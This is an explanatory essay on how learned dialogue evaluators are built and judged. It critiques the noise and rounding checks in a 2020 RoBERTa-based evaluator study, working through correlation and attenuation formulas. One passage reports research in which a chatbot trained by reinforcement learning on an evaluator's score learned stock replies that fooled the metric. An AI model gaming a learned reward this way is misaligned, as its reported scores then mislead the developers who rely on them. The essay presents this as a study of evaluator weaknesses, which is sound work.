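# Adding noise to human scores and rounding outputs as robustness checks for learned dialogue evaluators

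## How learned dialogue evaluators are built and judged

A learned dialogue evaluator is a model that scores a chatbot's replies, ideally as a person would. Developers want one because human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect every time a chatbot changes. To test an evaluator, researchers usually run it on replies that people have already rated and compute the correlation between its scores and the human ratings.

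In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) tested their own evaluator by adding random noise to the human scores and, separately, by rounding the evaluator's outputs to whole numbers. The correlation between the outputs and the human scores barely changed in either test, and they called the model "fairly robust". How much weight this result deserves depends on how evaluators work and what a correlation measures.

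### Why counting shared words fails

Open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation with no set task, has no direct test of success like checking whether a restaurant-booking chatbot booked the table. Early researchers therefore borrowed scores from machine translation, mainly BLEU, which counts the words and short word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. BLEU works reasonably well for translation because a sentence has a limited number of good translations.

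In conversation, though, good replies to the same message can have completely different wording. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one person asks what to do tonight and a friend suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" A chatbot answers "Nah, let's do something active." This answer is also good, but BLEU gives it a very low score because it shares no words with the reference. Extra reference replies help somewhat, but Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) consider it infeasible to collect enough of them to cover the space of good replies (*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*).

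In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) found that word-overlap scores correlated weakly with human ratings on Twitter conversations and not at all on technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs had reached a correlation of 0.39 on the Twitter data, but every message began with a marker identifying the speaker, and BLEU counted these markers as shared words. When Lowe and colleagues removed them, the correlation dropped to 0.08.

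### ADEM, RUBER and LLM judges

Lowe and colleagues proposed to learn the scoring from human ratings instead. Their model, ADEM, was the first widely known learned evaluator for open-domain chat. (An older system called PARADISE had fitted a regression to dialogue data in the 1990s, but it needed to know whether the user had completed a task.)

For the training data, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Some replies came from two retrieval systems, which pick an existing message from a corpus, others from a neural network that writes new text, and the rest from people. The researchers mixed these sources because a model can hardly learn to tell good replies from bad ones if it sees only one sort. They collected a single rating for each reply so that their budget would cover as many replies as possible.

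ADEM converts the conversation so far, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into three vectors, each a list of 50 numbers. The encoder that does this had previously learned to predict the next message in a conversation, and it stays fixed from then on. If c is the vector for the conversation, r the one for the reference reply and r̂ the one for the chatbot's reply, then

score = (cᵀ M r̂ + rᵀ N r̂ − α) / β

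The first term transforms the reply's vector with the matrix M and measures how closely the result lines up with the conversation's vector. The second term uses the matrix N to compare the reply with the reference reply in the same way. The constants α and β bring the total onto the five-point scale. The score still depends on the reference, though no longer through shared words, and now also depends on the conversation.

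Training adjusts only the entries of M and N, to minimise the sum of squared differences between ADEM's scores and the human scores plus a penalty on large entries. Before training, when M and N leave the vectors unchanged, the correlation between ADEM's scores and the human scores is about zero.

Training with squared error pushes an evaluator toward middle scores when it is uncertain. Suppose ADEM cannot tell whether a person would give a reply 1 or 5. Predicting 3 gives a squared error of 4 either way, while predicting 5 gives either 0 or 16, which averages 8. Lowe and colleagues observed that ADEM kept its scores too close to the human average, and they attributed this to the squared error loss. Its output spread, the standard deviation of its scores, was too small.

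On 616 test replies from conversations outside its training data, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 and a Spearman correlation of 0.428 with the human scores, compared with 0.120 and 0.051 for BLEU. This was a large improvement, but the correlation was still modest. A linear fit to ADEM's scores explains only about a fifth of the variance in the human scores (0.436² ≈ 0.19). No evaluator could have explained all of it, because each human score was one person's opinion. Lowe and colleagues also averaged the scores for each source of replies and found a correlation of 0.954 between ADEM's averages and the human ones, but that figure rests on four data points.

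RUBER (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) scores a reply by combining its similarity to the reference reply with a neural network's estimate of how well it fits the user's message. The network needs no human ratings because it learns to score the true reply to a message above a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the data.

LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or compare texts, have largely replaced both models. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation, with dialogue the most common task. Fewer than 1% of papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human raters, but only 16% of that year's papers checked a judge against people. The method of checking has hardly changed since ADEM. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, used Pearson and Spearman correlation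 to compare judges' overall scores for chatbot conversations with human ratings. They also found that even the best judges did poorly at spotting replies that lacked empathy or common sense.

### Three correlations on five replies

Take the friend's suggestion of a movie again, with five possible replies. The scores here are invented.

| Reply | Human score | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| My cat is a lawyer. | 1 | 2.0 |
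| I don't know. | 2 | 3.1 |
| Movies are long. | 3 | 2.7 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 4 | 3.0 |
| Sure, what's showing? | 5 | 4.2 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line. Both columns average 3. Subtracting the average leaves −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for the human scores, and −1.0, 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 1.2 for the evaluator. Multiply these in pairs and add up the products, which gives 4.3. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which are 10 and 2.54:

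4.3 / √(10 × 2.54) = 0.85

Spearman correlation uses only the rank order. People rank the replies 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from worst to best, and the evaluator ranks them 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 6. With n replies and no ties (a tie is two replies with the same score), the formula is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70

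Kendall correlation is based on whether people and the evaluator put each pair of replies in the same order. Five replies make ten pairs. The evaluator agrees with people on eight and disagrees on two, because it places "I don't know." above both the remark about long movies and the counter-proposal. When there are no ties, the correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

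Pearson is highest here because the evaluator gets the two extreme replies right and because one of its mistakes is small, with "I don't know." scored only 0.1 points above the counter-proposal. The two rank-based measures count that as a full reversal. Kendall values also tend to be lower than Spearman values on the same data. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, one LLM judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.845 with human ratings and a Kendall correlation of 0.739, on the same samples and the same general criteria. Comparing a Kendall figure from one paper with a Spearman figure from another may therefore suggest a difference in quality that does not exist.

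None of the three correlation measures depends on the evaluator's units, so halving all its scores and adding 2 would leave every correlation the same. An evaluator could score every reply between 2.9 and 3.1 and still reach a perfect correlation of 1.0, but its scores would be little help to a developer who wanted to know whether a particular reply deserved a 4.

### How far to trust the human scores

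The other column has problems of its own. One can think of a human score as the reply's real standing among raters plus some random error: a rater was tired, or misread the context. Reliability is the share of the variance in human scores that reflects real differences between replies:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

If the true-score variance and the error variance are both 1, reliability is 0.5. Averaging four independent ratings of each reply cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises reliability to 1/1.25, or 0.8. This is why most studies average several ratings. In Tao and colleagues' study, the average correlation between the nine volunteer raters was about 0.49. When Liu and colleagues split their raters at random into two groups, the groups' average scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.95. The two studies used different replies, so averaging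 may not explain the whole gap.

Random error in the human scores lowers their correlation with any evaluator, an effect known as attenuation. Raters can also make systematic errors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard distinction from measurement theory, in which random error affects reliability and systematic error affects validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they should. If all the raters favoured short replies, for example, they would agree closely, so their scores would be reliable but biased.

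Researchers often report the agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For ratings on a numerical scale, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same reply, and expected disagreement compares ratings from the whole pool, whichever reply they belong to. Suppose two raters give three replies the scores 1 and 2, 3 and 3, and 5 and 4. The squared differences within replies are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Across all fifteen possible pairs of the six ratings, the average is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no better than chance.

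Zhao and colleagues chose alpha because it handles any number of raters, different kinds of scale and missing ratings. They follow the convention that a value above 0.8 indicates good reliability, one between 0.67 and 0.8 permits tentative conclusions, and anything lower is not good enough. Alpha is still used in work on LLM judges. In *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, people and an LLM judge score the same conversations from 1 to 5. The paper reports alpha among the people and Spearman correlation between the people and the judge.

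Alpha describes the reliability of individual ratings, so the average of several ratings is more reliable than alpha suggests. Alpha can also be low when raters hardly disagree. Mendonça and colleagues asked annotators how human-like the simulated users in 600 dialogues were. The lowest rating was a 4 or a 5 for 98% of the dialogues, yet alpha was only 0.26. When nearly all ratings fall in such a narrow range, the expected disagreement is so small that minor differences between raters make up most of it.

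### Four meanings of "robust"

Zhao and colleagues use "robust" for an evaluator that generalises to new dialogues, for one that resists attempts to fool it, and for one whose correlation survives noise and rounding. An evaluator can have some of these properties without the others.

The noise check tests whether an evaluator is stable under rating error, meaning that its correlation with the human scores stays about the same when those scores become noisier. The check adds random Gaussian values to the human scores, leaves the evaluator's outputs unchanged, and measures the correlation again.

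A learned evaluator may be stable when its scores are re-expressed. The rounding check tests this by replacing each output with the nearest whole number and measuring the correlation with human scores again, while the human scores and the dialogue stay fixed. Changing the units, such as by halving every score, never affects the correlation, but rounding can because it merges scores that used to differ.

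Lowe and colleagues tested whether ADEM was accurate on new kinds of dialogue by retraining it with one source of replies left out and then scoring replies from that source. Pearson correlation with human scores averaged 0.13 over the four sources and was 0.03 for one of the retrieval systems. Part of the drop from 0.436 may come from the narrower range of quality within a single source, which lowers a correlation, but the results are still weak evidence that ADEM could judge a chatbot it wasn't trained on. LLM judges have a similar problem. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues ran a competition, described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), in which correlations were much lower on the newer test conversations than on the development conversations. They thought this was probably because every evaluator favoured the chatbot Mistral, which people ranked much lower.

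Finally, an evaluator may respond to the right changes in the text. Mehri and colleagues argue that a reply's score should stay roughly the same when the reply is paraphrased. The score should fall if the conversation is changed so that the reply no longer makes sense. For example, if the friend had asked "Have you heard of any good movies recently?", the same proposal to do something active would be a bad reply. A text perturbation test makes known changes like these and checks whether the score responds as it should. ADEM later did badly on such tests.

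In ADEM's test data, reply length had a correlation of 0.27 with human scores, more than twice BLEU's. Lowe and colleagues balanced their training data to stop ADEM from relying on length. An evaluator that only counted words would pass the rounding check perfectly, since its outputs are already whole numbers, but it would give a sensible reply and a nonsensical one of equal length the same score.

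## The 2020 study that added noise and rounded the scores

Zhao and colleagues, of Kyoto University, wanted an evaluator that agreed with people more closely than ADEM did and still worked on dialogues outside its training data. Most of their paper describes how they built one and how it compared with ADEM and RUBER. The noise and rounding checks take up two short paragraphs at the end of the last appendix.

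### The rated replies

The researchers took 100 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 open-domain conversations written by people, and gathered 20 possible replies to each. One was the reply from the original conversation, and one came at random from a different conversation. Neural networks wrote the other 18, using six networks, including two sizes of GPT-2, each with three methods of picking the next word. The replies therefore ranged from sensible to irrelevant.

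On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 185 workers rated 900 of the 2,000 replies for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Each reply received four ratings, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the ratings as outliers before calculating the human scores. They used 720 replies for training, 90 to decide when to stop training, and 90 as the test set. The main results all come from the test set, which included 13 replies from the original conversations.

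### An evaluator without a reference reply

ADEM and RUBER both compare a reply with a reference reply. Zhao and colleagues first tested how much this comparison contributes by removing the 13 original replies from the test set. The Pearson correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for RUBER's reference-based part and from 0.32 to 0.21 for ADEM's. The comparison makes it easy to recognise the reference itself but hardly helps to tell good replies from bad ones among the rest, so the researchers left the reference out.

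Zhao and colleagues also wanted to combine RUBER's training on unrated conversations, known as next-sentence prediction, with ADEM's training on human ratings. When they trained RUBER as usual and then further on the 720 rated replies, its Pearson correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.45.

Their own evaluator follows the same two stages but is built on RoBERTa-large, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text by filling in hidden words. RoBERTa reads the conversation and the reply together and produces a vector d. A small neural network then turns d into a number between 0 and 1, which a simple formula stretches to the raters' scale:

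score = 4 × network(d) + 1

A network output of 0.5 becomes a score of 3, and all scores range from 1 to 5. Training adjusts all of RoBERTa along with the small network, whereas ADEM's encoder stays fixed.

### Correlations on two collections of dialogue

| Evaluator | Pearson | Spearman | Output spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ADEM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| RUBER | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
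| RUBER, also trained on ratings | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| The same, without the reference | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa evaluator | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.26 |

The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.42, and the spread of the RoBERTa evaluator's scores was much closer to that than the others' were. Most of its advantage in correlation seems to come from RoBERTa, since the last version of RUBER in the table also uses no reference and had both kinds of training, but reached only 0.43. Dropping the reference doubled the spread of RUBER's scores but did not raise its correlation. BLEU's correlation is higher here than the 0.12 that Lowe and colleagues found on Twitter, probably because 13 of the 90 test replies are identical to the reference.

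The evaluator needed few ratings. With around 100 rated replies, it came close to the result for all 720.

Zhao and colleagues then collected ratings for another 900 replies, to conversations from PersonaChat, in which each speaker plays an assigned character. They trained evaluators on one collection and tested them on the other. These are the Pearson correlations:

| Trained on | Tested on | RoBERTa evaluator | RUBER |
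|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | PersonaChat | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| PersonaChat | PersonaChat | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| PersonaChat | DailyDialog | 0.50 | 0.06 |

RUBER was nearly useless on a collection it hadn't trained on. The RoBERTa evaluator did well when trained on one collection and tested on the other, but its performance dropped considerably when the two were swapped, and the researchers advised choosing the training data with care. However, according to the data summary in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, 2021), the replies in both collections came from the same families of text generators. The experiment therefore tests the evaluator on new conversations but not on a new kind of chatbot, where ADEM had failed.

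Zhao and Kawahara soon used their evaluator to approximate human judgement of chatbot replies in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation* (2020), citing its correlations of 0.64 and 0.66 as grounds for trusting it. Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, included both sets of 900 replies in a competition for evaluators and rated 9,500 further replies by the same procedure. They did not let entrants train directly on human scores because they thought that evaluators trained this way easily overfit to one data set and then do badly on new kinds of dialogue. The RoBERTa evaluator, trained on 720 human scores, would have broken this rule.

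### Four requirements for a robust evaluator

In the main text, Zhao and colleagues argued for robustness without using noise or rounding. They relied on a list of requirements from Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, who had found that ADEM gave most replies a score close to 2.75 and was easy to fool. According to this list, an evaluator should

- give high scores to varied valid replies,
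- be sensitive to grammar and relevance,
- not depend heavily on the reference reply,
- resist attempts to fool it.

The RoBERTa evaluator clearly meets the requirement about the reference reply, since it never sees one.

On varied replies, the researchers pointed to the results on PersonaChat and a further test on DailyDialog. Without the 13 original replies, the evaluator still reached a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman correlation of 0.64. This is good evidence that it can rank replies from different sources. But Sai and colleagues had asked for good replies to get high scores, which a correlation can't show. The RoBERTa evaluator's large output spread suggests that good replies did.

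The researchers also collected ratings of relevance and grammatical correctness. The evaluator's scores correlated well with relevance (Pearson 0.68) but hardly at all with grammar (0.09). The researchers found this understandable because a grammatical reply can still be inappropriate, and people's own ratings of appropriateness and grammar had a correlation of only 0.37. That explains part of the low correlation with grammar. If the evaluator picked up grammar only through appropriateness, with which its scores had a correlation of 0.64, one would expect a correlation with grammar of about 0.64 × 0.37 = 0.24. On 90 replies, a true value of 0.24 could plausibly come out as 0.09. The study contains no evidence that the evaluator reacts to bad grammar itself.

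Sai and colleagues had found that ADEM scored the stock reply "Fantastic! How are you?" above the reference reply in about 87% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they "have not found any magic responses" that always earned a high score from their evaluator. They did not describe how they had looked for one, and unless they searched seriously, the remark is weak evidence that their evaluator is hard to fool.

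Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues later automated such a search in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022). They trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning, with an evaluator's score as the reward, until it settled on replies that the evaluator scored highly. It often gave a single fixed reply or copied part of the conversation. One evaluator, MAUDE, gave "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" an average of 0.985 out of 1 across DailyDialog conversations, whatever they were about, compared with 0.898 for replies by people. Every evaluator in the experiment had a weakness of this kind. The RoBERTa evaluator was not included, so it is unknown whether it has one too.

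### The noise check and the rounding check

The noise check added noise to the human scores, but the appendix describes it as adding noise to the "input". This is confusing because the evaluator's input is the conversation and the reply, and the evaluator does not use the human scores when it scores a reply.

The researchers ran 100 trials, with random seeds from 1 to 100. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. At 0.1, the noise rarely moves a score by more than 0.2 points. At 0.5, it moves about a third of the scores by more than half a point, and about one in twenty by more than a whole point.

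The correlations in the two checks came out as follows:

| Condition | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rounded outputs | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The noise figures are presumably averages over the 100 trials. The paper does not give the variation between trials.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the stronger noise lowered the correlation more. But they considered 0.5 a high noise level that might "skew the original human judgement", and concluded that the evaluator "is not greatly affected by the noise". They called the effect of rounding "a minimal improvement". Overall, they wrote, "We believe this shows our model to be fairly robust."

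The main weakness of this verdict is that the researchers did not run either check on ADEM, RUBER or BLEU for comparison, although they had the scores of all three for the same 90 replies. They also did not say in advance how large a drop would have counted against their evaluator. The drop at 0.5 is about what noise of that size would cause for any evaluator with the same initial correlation. Rounding moves an output by at most half a point, which matters little when the outputs are widely spread. ADEM would have been an informative comparison for the rounding check because its output spread was only 0.51.

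### How precise a correlation from 90 replies is

The paper reports 0.64 without a confidence interval. The standard way to calculate one is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, and SAS's *The CORR Procedure* sets out the steps. Sample correlations do not follow a normal distribution, so the method first converts the correlation r into a quantity z that nearly does:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.64 / 0.36) = 0.758

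The standard error of z depends only on the number of replies n:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √87 = 0.107

The 95% interval for z is 0.758 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or 0.548 to 0.968. Converted back into correlations, this is 0.50 to 0.75. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a version of this calculation for Spearman correlation that multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). With it, the interval around 0.66 is 0.51 to 0.77.

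This is precise enough to support the study's main claim. ADEM's correlation of 0.34 has an interval from 0.14 to 0.51, which barely overlaps with the RoBERTa evaluator's. Even if the two correlations came from separate sets of 90 replies, the gap between them would be about 2.7 standard errors. However, the estimate is not precise enough to tell whether the RoBERTa evaluator's correlation with human scores is moderate or strong.

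The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Fisher's method assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed, but the human scores can't be. Their standard deviation is 1.42, close to the 1.41 expected if raters had used the five whole numbers equally often and much larger than a bell curve on this scale would have. The method also treats the replies as independent, but the 900 replies come from only 100 conversations, so a hard conversation may affect several replies at once.

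Resampling avoids assuming normality. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which compares LLM judges with human raters, draws 5,000 new samples from its set of responses, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation for each. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Deutsch and colleagues found that, for evaluators of summaries, resampling both the source documents and the systems that wrote the summaries worked best. The equivalent here would be to resample both whole conversations and text generators.

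Running 100 noise trials may look like a similar safeguard, but it deals with a different source of uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a test result into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from which items the researchers happened to test on, and prediction variance arises because a model may answer the same item differently each time. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance. In the noise check, the random values added to the human scores correspond to the model's varying answers. With noise of 0.5, the correlation would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 across trials, and averaging 100 trials would reduce this to 0.003. The standard error due to the choice of replies is about 0.06, and running more trials would not reduce it, because every trial uses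 the same 90 replies.

The interval leaves the starting correlation uncertain, but it does not mean that the drop from 0.64 to 0.61 is a fluke. Both figures come from the same replies and outputs, so an unusually easy set of 90 would raise both. Wang recommends comparing models on the same questions for this reason.

Narrowing the interval would require testing on more rated replies, which Zhao and colleagues already had. They could have divided the 900 replies into ten parts and trained ten evaluators, each tested on the part left out of its training. A correlation of 0.64 across all 900 replies would have had an interval of about 0.60 to 0.68.

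## Gaussian noise added to the human scores

Random noise in the human scores lowers a Pearson correlation by a percentage that depends only on the standard deviations of the noise and the scores, so researchers can calculate it beforehand with a formula from 1904. For the stronger noise that Zhao and colleagues added, the formula predicts a drop from 0.64 to 0.60, and they reported 0.61. More rated replies would have given them a more precise correlation, but the noise check would have come out much the same.

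### How noise lowers a correlation

Take the five invented replies to the friend's suggestion of a movie again, this time with some noise in the human scores.

| Reply | Human score | Noise | Noisy human score | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My cat is a lawyer. | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| I don't know. | 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Movies are long. | 3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Nah, let's do something active. | 4 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
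| Sure, what's showing? | 5 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The noise values average zero and have no correlation with either the human scores or the evaluator's. Without noise, the Pearson correlation was 4.3 / √(10 × 2.54) = 0.85. The noisy human scores still average 3, and their distances from that average are −1.3, −1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 2.7. Multiplying these by the evaluator's distances (−1.0, 0.1, −0.3, 0 and 1.2) and adding up the products gives 4.3 again. But the sum of squares for the human scores has risen from 10 to 12.3, so the correlation is now

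4.3 / √(12.3 × 2.54) = 0.77

The noise raised some of the products and lowered others, and these changes cancelled out, but the squares of the noise can't cancel because none is negative. With real random noise, the changes to the products cancel only on average, so a single draw may lower the correlation by more or less than this, or even raise it.

The general case works the same way. Let S be the standard deviation of the human scores, s that of the noise, and r the correlation before adding noise. If the noise is independent of both the human scores and the evaluator's scores, then

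- the covariance between the human scores and the evaluator's scores stays the same on average,
- the variance of the human scores rises from S² to S² + s²,
- the evaluator's output spread does not change.

A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The only part that changes is the standard deviation of the human scores, which goes from S to √(S² + s²). The expected correlation is therefore about

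r × S / √(S² + s²)

This is the attenuation formula for error in one of the two sets of scores. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation*, derive a version with independent error in both sets and credit it to Charles Spearman. Setting one of the two errors to zero gives the formula above.

The square of the factor, S² / (S² + s²), is the reliability that the noisy scores would have if the original human scores contained no error. The original scores do contain some error, but it has already lowered r and is included in S, so the formula needs no adjustment for it.

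A larger sample does not reduce attenuation, as *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes right after its proof. With 900 test replies instead of 90, the expected gap between the correlations before and after adding noise would have been the same.

### The predicted and reported drops

The human scores in the 2020 study had a standard deviation of 1.42. For noise of 0.1 the factor is

1.42 / √(1.42² + 0.1²) = 0.998

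and for noise of 0.5 it is

1.42 / √(1.42² + 0.5²) = 0.943

Multiplying these by 0.64 gives 0.64 and 0.60. The drops are small because variances add, not standard deviations. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is about a third as large as the standard deviation of the human scores, but it only raises that standard deviation from 1.42 to 1.51.

The reported correlation for the stronger noise is 0.61, not the predicted 0.60. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. An original correlation reported as 0.64 could be anywhere from 0.635 to 0.645, and if it was above about 0.641, the prediction also rounds to 0.61. Chance could explain it too, since the unrounded prediction from 0.64 is 0.604 and even an average over 100 trials is uncertain by about 0.003. The researchers may also have cut off noisy scores at 1 and 5 to keep them on the scale. This would have removed some of the noise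 from the highest and lowest scores and raised the prediction to about 0.61, though the paper doesn't mention it.

The formula applies to Pearson correlation, but the Spearman figures behave similarly. The drop from 0.66 to 0.62 is about 6%, as for Pearson. Noise of only 0.1 lowered Spearman from 0.66 to 0.65 while Pearson stayed at 0.64, probably because of ties among the human scores. Each human score is the average of about three whole-number ratings, so many replies share a score and therefore a rank. Even tiny noise breaks these ties at random.

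If the 90 human scores had been spread evenly over five values, breaking all the ties would have raised the variance of the ranks by about 4%. The attenuation argument applies to ranks as it does to scores, and it predicts that this increase would lower the correlation from 0.66 to 0.65. More distinct values would mean fewer ties and a smaller drop.

### The same percentage for every evaluator

The only number in the formula that depends on the evaluator is r, its correlation before noise is added, so its architecture, training data and output spread make no further difference. Zhao and colleagues ran the noise check only on their RoBERTa evaluator, but the formula gives the expected result for the others. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical evaluators, one that reproduces the human scores exactly and one that assigns scores at random.

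| Evaluator | Pearson, no noise | Predicted, noise of 0.5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa evaluator | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.036 |
| RUBER | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.021 |
| ADEM | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.019 |
| BLEU | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.018 |
| Perfect evaluator | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.057 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The noise reduces every nonzero correlation by 5.7% of its value. In absolute terms, the RoBERTa evaluator loses twice as much as BLEU, the perfect evaluator loses the most, and the random evaluator loses nothing. A small absolute drop therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is robust.

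The percentage does depend on the test replies. Those in the 2020 study varied widely in quality, which gave the human scores a large standard deviation. Suppose all the replies had come from one fairly good chatbot and the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.5. If an evaluator still reached a correlation of 0.64 on these replies, the same noise would lower it to 0.45, and the evaluator would look fragile only because the test set had changed.

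Lowering the RoBERTa evaluator's correlation to ADEM's original 0.34 would also have required noise with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, on a scale that spans only four points.

Zhao and colleagues presented the added noise as a test of their evaluator in 2020. Lowe and colleagues had already added Gaussian noise to human scores in their 2017 paper on ADEM, but only to make their scatter plots easier to read. Their human scores were whole numbers, so the points in a plot would have piled up on five lines, and the noise spread them out enough for readers to see where most of them lay. They note in the caption that this comes "at the expense of appearing less correlated". They wrote the noise as N(0, 0.3), where 0.3 could be the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.55, slightly more than that of the stronger noise in the 2020 check.

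### Noise in the test ratings or in the training ratings

The calculations so far assume that the noise was added to the human scores of the 90 test replies, but Zhao and colleagues do not specify this. They call the human scores the "input", which is what human scores are during training, so the passage could also describe 100 evaluators, each trained on a different noisy version of the 720 training scores.

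The figures fit the test scores better. If only the training scores had been noisy, the researchers would have compared the evaluators' outputs with clean human scores, and the attenuation formula would not apply. The correlation could then fall only if the noise had made the evaluators themselves worse, and there is reason to expect very little of that. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.64 leaves about 59% of the variance in the human scores unexplained:

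(1 − 0.64²) × 1.42² = 1.19

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to this, raising it from 1.19 to 1.44. In an ordinary regression, the precision of the fit depends on the unexplained variance divided by the number of examples, so training on 720 noisy scores is about as good as training on 600 clean ones (720 × 1.19 / 1.44 = 595). This is only a rough guide, because fine-tuning a large language model isn't an ordinary regression. But since around 100 rated replies were nearly enough, losing the equivalent of 120 out of 720 should hardly matter.

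The amount of computation also suggests that the noise was added to the test scores. Adding it to the training scores would have meant training RoBERTa-large 200 times, with 100 trials at each of two noise levels. The second stage of training allowed up to 50 passes through the 720 replies in batches of three, or as many as 12,000 updates per run. Adding noise to 90 test scores and recalculating a correlation takes almost no time. If the researchers had trained 200 models, they would probably have written more than a few lines about them in an appendix.

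The figures can't rule out that noise was added to both the training scores and the test scores, because the extra loss from training on noisy scores would be too small to see. But the work of retraining makes this unlikely.

Retraining would have been a test of something else, namely whether the training method copes with unreliable ratings. In theory it should cope well if it minimises squared error, as ADEM's does. Let h be a reply's human score, f the evaluator's prediction and e the noise. The average squared error over many draws of the noise is

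average of (f − h − e)² = (f − h)² − 2(f − h) × (average of e) + (average of e²) = (f − h)² + s²

The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero, leaving the squared error without noise plus a constant. Suppose a reply has a human score of 4 and the noise is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. A prediction of 4 then has an average squared error of 0.25 instead of 0, and a prediction of 3 has 1.25 instead of 1. The noise adds 0.25 to every prediction's average squared error, so the best prediction is still 4.

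The middle term vanishes only on average, but in a real training run each reply has one noisy score that stays the same on every pass through the data. A model as large as RoBERTa can memorise 720 such scores, including the noise. Zhao and colleagues stopped training early, which guards against memorising in general. Retraining on noisy ratings could have shown whether early stopping was enough in that case too.

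The answer would have been useful to anyone with a fixed budget for ratings. If noise does little harm in training, it is probably better to collect one rating each for many training replies than several each for fewer. This is less clear for the test set, where noise lowers the reported correlation however good the evaluator is.

### What researchers can learn from the noise check

The check does show how much random rating error of a given size would lower a reported correlation. This could be useful to a researcher planning a study whose ratings may be noisier than those of the last one. For example, noise with a standard deviation of one point would lower the RoBERTa evaluator's correlation from 0.64 to about 0.52. The formula gives this result directly, so running 100 trials is unnecessary.

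The calculation also works in reverse. If researchers know the reliability of the human scores, they can use Spearman's correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability to estimate the correlation without rating error. For the noise check, this gives 0.61 / 0.943 = 0.65, the original correlation apart from rounding. In most studies the size of the error is unknown, so researchers have to estimate reliability by measuring the same things twice and correlating the two sets of measurements. Biologists do this too, for example in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast.

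Repeated trials are more useful for comparing two evaluators. In each trial, the researcher correlates each evaluator's scores with the same noisy human scores and records which evaluator has the higher correlation and by how much. The variation between trials then matters more than the average.

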